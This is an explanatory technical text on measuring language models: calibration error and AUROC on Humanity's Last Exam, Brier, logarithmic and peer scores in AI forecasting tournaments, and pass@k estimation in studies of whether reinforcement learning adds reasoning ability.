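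| Model | Accuracy | Error from token probabilities | Error from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 8.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 12.5 | 70.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 31.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 49.7 | 78.3 |

All five models stated far more confidence than their accuracy or token probabilities justified. Mistral's calibration ranked second-best by one method and second-worst by the other. On easier benchmarks, the two calibration errors were usually close, or stated confidence had the lower one. The five models are much smaller than those at the top of the HLE leaderboard, so the figures don't show how large the difference between the two errors would be for those larger models.

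Even within one method, confidence can be calculated in different ways. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 40%, the other answer letters 10% in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 50%. Its confidence in B is 40% if every possible output counts, or 80% if only the valid letters count. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice shifted the calibration error by 15 points on average. A model asked to state its confidence may also fail to give a readable number. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral gave one in only 0.2% of its responses on a test of sentiment.

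### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether a model is more confident when it is right, which calibration error does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right scores 50%, and one that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones scores 100%.

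For example, a model might give three right answers with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong answers with 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in every pair except 60% against 70%, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Halving every confidence score would not change AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Model A in the earlier ten-task example is right half the time and its stated confidence is always 50%, so its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 50%. Another model is also right half the time, but its stated confidence is 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 100%, but its root-mean-square calibration error is large and depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. The error is 69 points if the evaluator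 groups the two kinds of answer separately, and 48.5 points if the evaluator uses ten equal confidence ranges, which puts both kinds in the top range.

The model that gives confidences of 99% and 98% is far more useful to anyone with a record of its past results, because they can trust answers at 99% and discard those at 98%. Model A's confidence is the same for every answer, so relabeling it would not help them decide which answers to trust.

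AUROC depends on the mix of questions. On a test that mixes primary-school sums with unsolved problems, a model can get a high AUROC just by telling the two apart. It may do much worse on HLE, where almost every question is hard. AUROC is also imprecise when a model gets few answers right. GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% amounts to about 68 right answers, and every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one would involve one of those.

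### Confidence in an answer and in the model

When a model's answers to the same question vary, it can estimate either the chance that the answer it has just given is right or p, its chance of answering the question correctly on any given attempt. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) calls agreement with the first probability "response calibration" and agreement with the second "capability calibration".

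If p is 0.7, the ideal confidence in the model's capability is 70%. The ideal confidence in a particular response is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong, because that response is already fixed. Yang and colleagues show how the two are related using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and its target. For a confidence that depends only on the question,

response score = capability score + average of p(1 − p),

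where the response score is an average over the answers that the model might give. In the example, a confidence of 70% has a capability score of zero, which is perfect, but a response score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The extra 0.21 comes from the randomness of the model's answers and would remain even if the model knew its own success rate exactly.

The difference between whether one response is right and p, the model's chance of answering correctly, matters when predicting the results of repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. They compared perfect knowledge of whether one response was right with an imperfect estimate of p from a probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity. For a single attempt, the two had similar squared errors, 0.054 and 0.047. For the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, knowledge of the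 one response had an error of 0.154, and the probe had an error of 0.013. A model with a p of one half will often fail a single attempt, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64.

Estimates of p can also help a developer decide which questions to attempt more times. HLE tests response calibration, since the model states its confidence alongside a particular answer. Scale Labs sets the temperature to zero where it can, which makes answers vary less and brings the two kinds of confidence closer.

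### Are more accurate models better calibrated?

More accurate models usually have lower calibration errors on HLE. The 22 models on Scale Labs' leaderboard with accuracy below 10% have errors from 69 to 89 points, while the published errors for models above 30% range from 20 to 57. Much of this difference would appear even if the models' confidence had stayed the same, because higher accuracy reduces the error of any overconfident model.

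Comparing models of similar accuracy removes most of that effect, but large differences in calibration error remain. Besides the pair at 46% accuracy with errors of 20 and 51, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025 had one model with 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72 and another with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34. A model's accuracy on HLE is therefore not enough to predict its calibration.

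*ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found different leaders on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, even though the Brier score also rewards accuracy, which favored Gemini. A human tester ranked among the top three with a Brier score of 0.105, despite an accuracy of only 70.5%. One tester can't represent people in general, but the result shows that someone can know less than a model and still judge their own answers about as well as the best models do.

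The same benchmark includes questions that the models lack the information to answer. The models treated their answers as guesses and generally gave 25% confidence, but they were right much more often than that. They were underconfident on these questions, whereas the models tested at HLE's launch were overconfident.

Results with AUROC, which does not reward accuracy directly, support the same conclusion. Kapikiran and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions, and the most accurate model never had the highest AUROC. They compared GPT-4.1 in detail with Ministral 3 3B, a small model with roughly half its accuracy. The table shows each model's best AUROC from nine ways of obtaining confidence.

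| Questions | GPT-4.1 | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 71% | 62% |
| MMLU | 62% | 72% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 67% | 74% |

Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results inflates both models' scores, and the choice of method affects the score as much as the choice of model. GPT-4.1's AUROC on TruthfulQA ranged from 48% to 71% depending on the method. The comparison may also favor the small model, because each model had to detect its own mistakes and a weaker model probably makes more obvious ones. The results are good evidence against assuming that the most accurate model has the most useful confidence, but weaker evidence that self-assessment doesn't improve with ability, especially since GPT-4.1 is well behind the best current models.

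### When calibration is a capability

A developer could lower a model's calibration error on HLE with one line in the prompt. If the model usually gets 45% of the questions right, an instruction to state 45% every time would bring the error close to zero. The instruction would change how the model reports confidence without making it better at chemistry or at recognizing its own mistakes, so in this case calibration is separate from capability.

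Past results can be used to correct stated confidence in a similar way. In the invented table of 100 answers, only 30% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right, so software could replace 90% with 30%. This correction works only for similar questions. On school arithmetic, it would make a strong model's stated confidence far too low.

Staying calibrated across easy and hard questions, without being told which are which, is a capability. The model has to distinguish questions it is likely to answer correctly from those it is likely to get wrong, and it can't do that by always reporting the same confidence or by applying a single correction to its confidence. Calibration is also part of the task when the model must output a probability, such as a forecast or the chance that a patient has a disease, or decide whether to act or ask a person.

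Such uses need a test on the actual work. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) had open models answer questions about the records of 183 patients undergoing breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The best model answered 95.3% correctly, but calibration varied considerably between models. The researchers recommend that hospitals consider both accuracy and calibration before adopting a model. If a hospital accepted answers above 90% confidence and sent the rest to a doctor, more errors would go unchecked with an overconfident model, and the doctor would have to recheck correct answers from an underconfident one.

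## Probability scores in forecasting tournaments

A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster's probability was good, since events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. The same is true of a model's confidence in a single answer.

Measuring accuracy by counting every forecast above 50% as a yes would treat 51% and 99% as the same forecast. It would also reward always giving the same answer when most questions turn out that way. In a spring 2025 tournament for AI bots on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, 80% of the yes-or-no questions turned out No, so a bot that always answered No would have been 80% accurate.

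### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a forecast q is (q − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Tournaments average it over many questions, and lower is better. Forecasting 50% on every question gives a score of 0.25. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) used this as its no-information benchmark when it compared GPT-4 with a human crowd. It found the crowd more accurate.

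The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and every other score is negative.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

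With either score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the one it reports. By its own reckoning, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, because the slope of its expected value, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it.

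Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but this doesn't always give them the best chance of ranking first. Suppose a tournament has one question, and ten forecasters all believe the event is 70% likely. If nine report 70% and one reports 100%, that one has a worse expected score than the others but a 70% chance of finishing alone in first place. Prizes for the top places therefore give forecasters some reason to exaggerate, especially when there are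 few questions.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The average Brier score can be split into three parts. Group the forecasts by their stated probability, so that group k contains a share wₖ of all the forecasts, each stating qₖ. Let oₖ be the share of events in that group that happened, and b the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

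The first sum is the calibration term, which is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error described in the previous section. The second sum is resolution, which is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The final term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

Three hypothetical forecasters each give probabilities for the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. The first always gives the base rate of 20%. The second gives 80% for 20 events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen. The third divides the events into the same two groups but gives 100% for the first group and 0% for the second.

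| Forecasts | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80% or 5% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The forecaster who always states 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish events that happen from those that don't, so their AUROC is 50%. The overconfident forecaster has a far better Brier score but the worst logarithmic score, minus infinity, because they assigned zero probability to eight outcomes that occurred.

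Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that statistically corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Like the corrections to stated confidence in the previous section, this can reduce the calibration term, but it leaves resolution the same if it only assigns each group of forecasts a new probability and doesn't change which forecasts are grouped together.

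The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If only 5% of events happen, a forecaster who always states 5% scores 0.0475, which looks better than the 0.07 of the skilled forecaster in the table.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

Metaculus deals with differences in difficulty by comparing forecasters on each question. On a yes-or-no question, its peer score is

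100 × (ln q − average of ln qᵢ),

where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and the qᵢ are the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. The scores on a question add up to zero. A surprising event hurts everybody's logarithmic score, but only those who were more surprised than the rest get a negative peer score. The ordinary peer score covers the whole time a question is open. For its bot tournaments, Metaculus uses the forecasts standing when the question closes.

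The same forecast can earn very different peer scores. If an event happens and a forecaster gave it 60%, the score is 69 points against rivals who all said 30%, and −29 points against rivals who all said 80%. Rankings also depend heavily on the other entrants. A bot that Metaculus built around GPT-4o finished 4th in the third quarter of 2024 and then 17th, 44th and 82nd in the next three tournaments, although it changed only slightly. The number of entrants varied, but the bot came second from last in the third of those tournaments.

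Ranks also depend on who counts as a competitor. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone ahead of it was therefore in this group, and nearly all of those it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

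### Individual ranks in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus releases new topical questions each week for the Cup, which is open to both people and bots. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The best AI system had come eighth a year earlier, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025), and in spring 2026 two people finished ahead of a bot from the company Preseen.

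Each Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, warns that luck plays a large part. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduced the summer standings from late in the contest, on 20 August, when bots held first, fourth and fifth place. By the end, a second bot had passed the two people in second and third.

Such ranks reflect skill only loosely, as confidence intervals from another Metaculus contest illustrate. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ranked ten professional forecasters and the bots individually on 99 shared questions. The top professional averaged 25.3 points, with a 95% interval of 18.9 to 31.7. The top bot, in tenth place, averaged 20.5, with an interval of 14.4 to 26.5. With only fifty questions, the intervals would be about 40% wider. Comparing forecasters question by question would be more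 precise, but a rerun would still be unlikely to produce the same order.

The September result is good evidence that the best AI systems can compete with the best human entrants, but much weaker evidence that the two winning systems forecast better than the person in third place.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The team comparison tests a narrower claim with less noise. Metaculus combines the forecasts of its ten professionals, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and does the same for ten bots. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots would score about −20 if they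 gave the actual outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

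The summer figures cover questions from May to August. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead as 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is an approximation calculated from those two numbers. The summer gap was smaller than the spring gap, but its interval is wider, so the evidence for near-equality is weaker. Either the professionals or the bots might be six points better.

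The bots' gain since 2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and for spring 2026 are far apart. Little of the gain is due to the later tournament having fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst. With the spring 2026 mix of question types, the bots' 2025 scores would have averaged about −18 instead of −20.

Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring 2026, yet the two teams' scores were nearly level. Pooling forecasts helped the bots, since the best individual bot scored −4.5 against the professional team. It may have helped the professionals less because, at least in the 2025 tournament, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each person's forecast already drew on the others' work. In the summer, four professionals beat every bot.

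Larger teams of bots did worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1 against the professionals. The claim that AI forecasters have caught up is therefore defensible for ten selected systems but false for the typical entrant.

The professionals also outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the questions were unrelated and each side were equally likely to win each one, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred tournaments. The professionals were therefore probably more likely to make the closer forecast on a given question, even though the average scores don't show which team was better.

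All of these bots are built around language models, and they usually search the news and combine several forecasts into one. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus runs its own bots with a single prompt. Those simple bots made the top ten in every earlier tournament but not in spring 2026, which suggests that the surrounding software now matters more. In November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialized systems.

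### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Its questions are either dataset questions, generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, or market questions, taken from prediction platforms including Polymarket and Metaculus.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, a gap in the superforecasters' favor at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Those results don't rule out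 equality, but they would also be unsurprising if the superforecasters were somewhat better.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, 17 systems did better than the superforecasters. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because dataset questions mostly require looking up figures and past rates.

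The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. For later questions, the institute estimates how the superforecasters would have done. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

The market questions have another weakness. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so they can match the market's score by copying it, without any forecasting skill. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the price they were given, using figures from 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. Without that correction, about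 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would appear to beat it by chance at the usual 5% level.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects that if an AI is anchored to market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does, including when traders overreact. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection can be tested. If an AI's forecasts contain information that the price lacks, combining the two should be more accurate than using the price alone. According to Flahavan, Bridgewater's system passed this test on heavily traded markets, although its own forecasts were less accurate than the price. A ForecastBench rank near the market's doesn't show whether a system adds information in this way or only copies the price.

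### Few questions and related outcomes

Detecting a small gap between good forecasters takes many questions. Judging by the spread of scores in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, a test would need nearly 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, and about 2,600 for a gap of one point. The professionals and bots in that tournament had 99 questions in common.

Even those numbers hold only if the questions are unrelated. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts of 16 US elections, made the day before the vote. One race, in Alaska, was still undecided. If the Democrat won it, the average Brier score would be 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket's prices. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The result of that one race could therefore change either average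 by more than the 0.015 gap in the first case.

Most of that gap comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, which together contribute about 0.012. The Democrat won all four, and the superforecasters had given the Democrat a higher chance in each. A national swing toward one party affects many races at once, so the four results are closer to one success than to four. If the scores on n questions all have a correlation of r with one another, they contain as much information as

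n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated questions. With 16 races and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. In its bot tournaments, Metaculus gives related questions a weight below 1 to limit this problem.

Conditional forecasts have even fewer usable outcomes. A forecaster might be asked how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, but only one party wins, so nobody learns what would have happened if another had won. Alexander lists making such forecasts among the abilities researchers still need to test.

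### The penalty for extreme errors

The choice between the two scores matters most for unlikely events. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true chance of 10% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0081, the same amount as forecasting 50% for an event with a true chance of 41%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about nine times as heavily as the second.

A single unexpected outcome can therefore decide a close contest. If the professionals give an event 10%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. Over 99 questions, this lowers their average by 2.3 points, more than the gap in spring 2026. The same question would change the average difference in Brier scores by less than 0.002.

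The logarithmic score suits decisions that depend on the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk, such as whether to insure against a disaster. Its results also depend on how a tournament handles implausible forecasts. Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's expected range, to avoid extremely bad scores. As Metaculus acknowledges, this means bots aren't penalized for their worst numeric forecasts, although its website also prevents people from submitting such forecasts.

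## Pass@k and whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Pass@k measures how often a model solves a problem in at least one of k attempts. It suits tasks like programming, where a user can ask for many versions of a program and keep one that works. Since 2025, researchers have also used it to study whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more likely to use the ones they have.

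### Programs and unit tests

Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to score programs a model had translated from pseudocode. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it to score Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on HumanEval, a programming test they wrote to evaluate the model.

Chen and colleagues ran each program against unit tests, with an average of 7.7 per problem. Earlier evaluations had often compared a program's text with a reference solution, which works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

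Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Three of the problems, which Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in one attempt, show where the extra successes come from. With 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so the average over the three rises from 36% to 80%.

The score for 100 attempts assumes there is a way to identify a working program. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the unit tests to choose among 100 programs. When they instead chose the program whose tokens were most probable on average under the model, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points over a single attempt rather than 40.

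Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to succeed. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Testing two models at a single temperature can therefore favor one of them at some values of k.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a task with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the task's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could make k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but then every task scores 0 or 1 and the average is noisy.

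Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counted the successes, c. They then calculated the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, which gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a success and the estimate is 1.

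Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed success rate of 0.2 as if it were p and gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because it is equivalent to picking five of the ten attempts and putting each one back before the next pick. The same attempt can come up more than once, so the picks often include fewer than five different attempts. The other estimator averages over every possible set of five different attempts. The attempts are independent, so each set has the correct chance of including a success, and the average is unbiased.

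If p is 0.2, the plug-in estimate equals the true value when two of the ten attempts succeed, but ten attempts often produce some other number of successes.

| Successes in 10 attempts | How often, if p = 0.2 | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 or more | 3% | at least 0.97 | over 0.99 |
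| **Average** | | **0.59** | **0.67** |

Both estimates are zero when every attempt fails. The unbiased estimator compensates by being higher than the plug-in estimate in the other cases. It can still be noisy, especially when the number of attempts, n, equals k, because each task then scores either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100.

### Trained models against their base models

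A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers can then train it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, was central to the rise of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

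Reinforcement learning clearly raises pass@1. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They reasoned that a trained model with new abilities should solve more problems than its base model even when both get many attempts.

The study compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. It used six mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two visual reasoning benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Both versions used the same temperature and the same prompt, which contained no worked examples. Leaving out examples probably handicapped the base models, which often produced badly formatted answers. In programming and visual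 reasoning, the starting models had already received other training after pretraining, so those comparisons isolate the effect of reinforcement learning but don't involve true base models.

The trained models had higher pass rates at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level math and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two trained models with especially strong results on AIME led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but the base models still overtook them as k grew.

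Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on Omni-MATH problems with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
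| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. The narrowing in this experiment depended heavily on how long the training lasted. After 150 steps, pass@256 on the test problems had fallen by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems out of 821. In a comparison of six algorithms, three others scored slightly above the base model. Most of the loss came later, when pass@1 on the test problems was barely rising.

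The lists of solved problems support the conclusion more directly. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a published extract from a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, though they checked this on only two problems.

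Less varied output explains part of the trained model's lower pass@k. Raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's.

Pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them. Yue and colleagues tested a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. It scored well above the base model at both small and large k.

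A model can guess a right answer, and more attempts make a lucky guess more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model solved, where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers a model could guess without reasoning. The base model had a correctly reasoned solution for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out an ambiguous one, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The GSM8K result is fairly reassuring, but six problems are too few to show how much guessing matters on AIME.

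### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts at each. Models don't guess at random, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning and that pass@k counts those answers as correct.

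Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. With d such attempts out of n, the estimator becomes

1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

If only one of the two right answers in the earlier example came from sound reasoning, counting only that one lowers pass@5 from 0.78 to 0.50.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check each one several times. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model led on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even when a solution counted only if it passed every check. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems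 appeared after the base model's training data ended.

By the new metric, training helped little on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve the problems within a few attempts, and not at all on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found their 9-point gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't carry over to Minerva's physics problems and varied answer formats.

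The judge is another source of doubt. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand, but acknowledge that it makes mistakes and is sometimes inconsistent. They also require correct reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for a solution even if it did not guess the answer.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that training that checks only answers will also improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, then soundly reasoned attempts get above-average rewards, and training makes them more likely. The argument applies to the training problems and doesn't guarantee improvement on new ones. It also fails where a model's faulty habits produce right answers.

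Guessing is a less plausible explanation in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck, yet Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern there as in mathematics. So although lucky answers account for some of the base models' successes at large k, they probably don't account for all of them. However, Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from AceReason-Nemotron's developers, whose trained model kept its lead over the starting model on a newer programming benchmark.

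### Cover@tau

An evaluator can also require a model to solve a problem reasonably often, instead of examining its reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@tau as the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. Model A in the earlier ten-task example succeeds half the time on every task, so its Cover@tau is 100% for any τ up to 0.5 and zero above that. Model B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, so its Cover@tau is 50% for every τ above zero.

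Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@tau over all values of τ. To see why, start with a single task. The slope of 1 − (1 − τ)^k is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so adding up the slope from zero to p gives

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The task contributes to the total only at values of τ no greater than p, which are the values at which it counts towards Cover@tau. Averaging over tasks therefore gives

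pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1 for every k. With k = 1 they are all equal, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@tau. As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to very low success rates.

| Attempts (k) | Weight on τ below 1% | Weight on τ below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 128 | 72% | over 99.99% |
| 1,024 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

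At large k, pass@k depends on whether a model ever succeeds, and hardly at all on how often. Suppose that training on a set of 100 problems raises the success probability from 50% to 100% on 50 of them, lowers it from 1% to zero on ten, and leaves the other 40 unchanged. Pass@1 rises by 24.9 points. Pass@128 falls by 7.2 points, because the model can no longer solve the ten problems, and the 50 improved ones were already almost certain to be solved within 128 attempts. Most users would consider the trained model far better. Yue and colleagues found this pattern of higher pass@1 and lower pass@k at large k.

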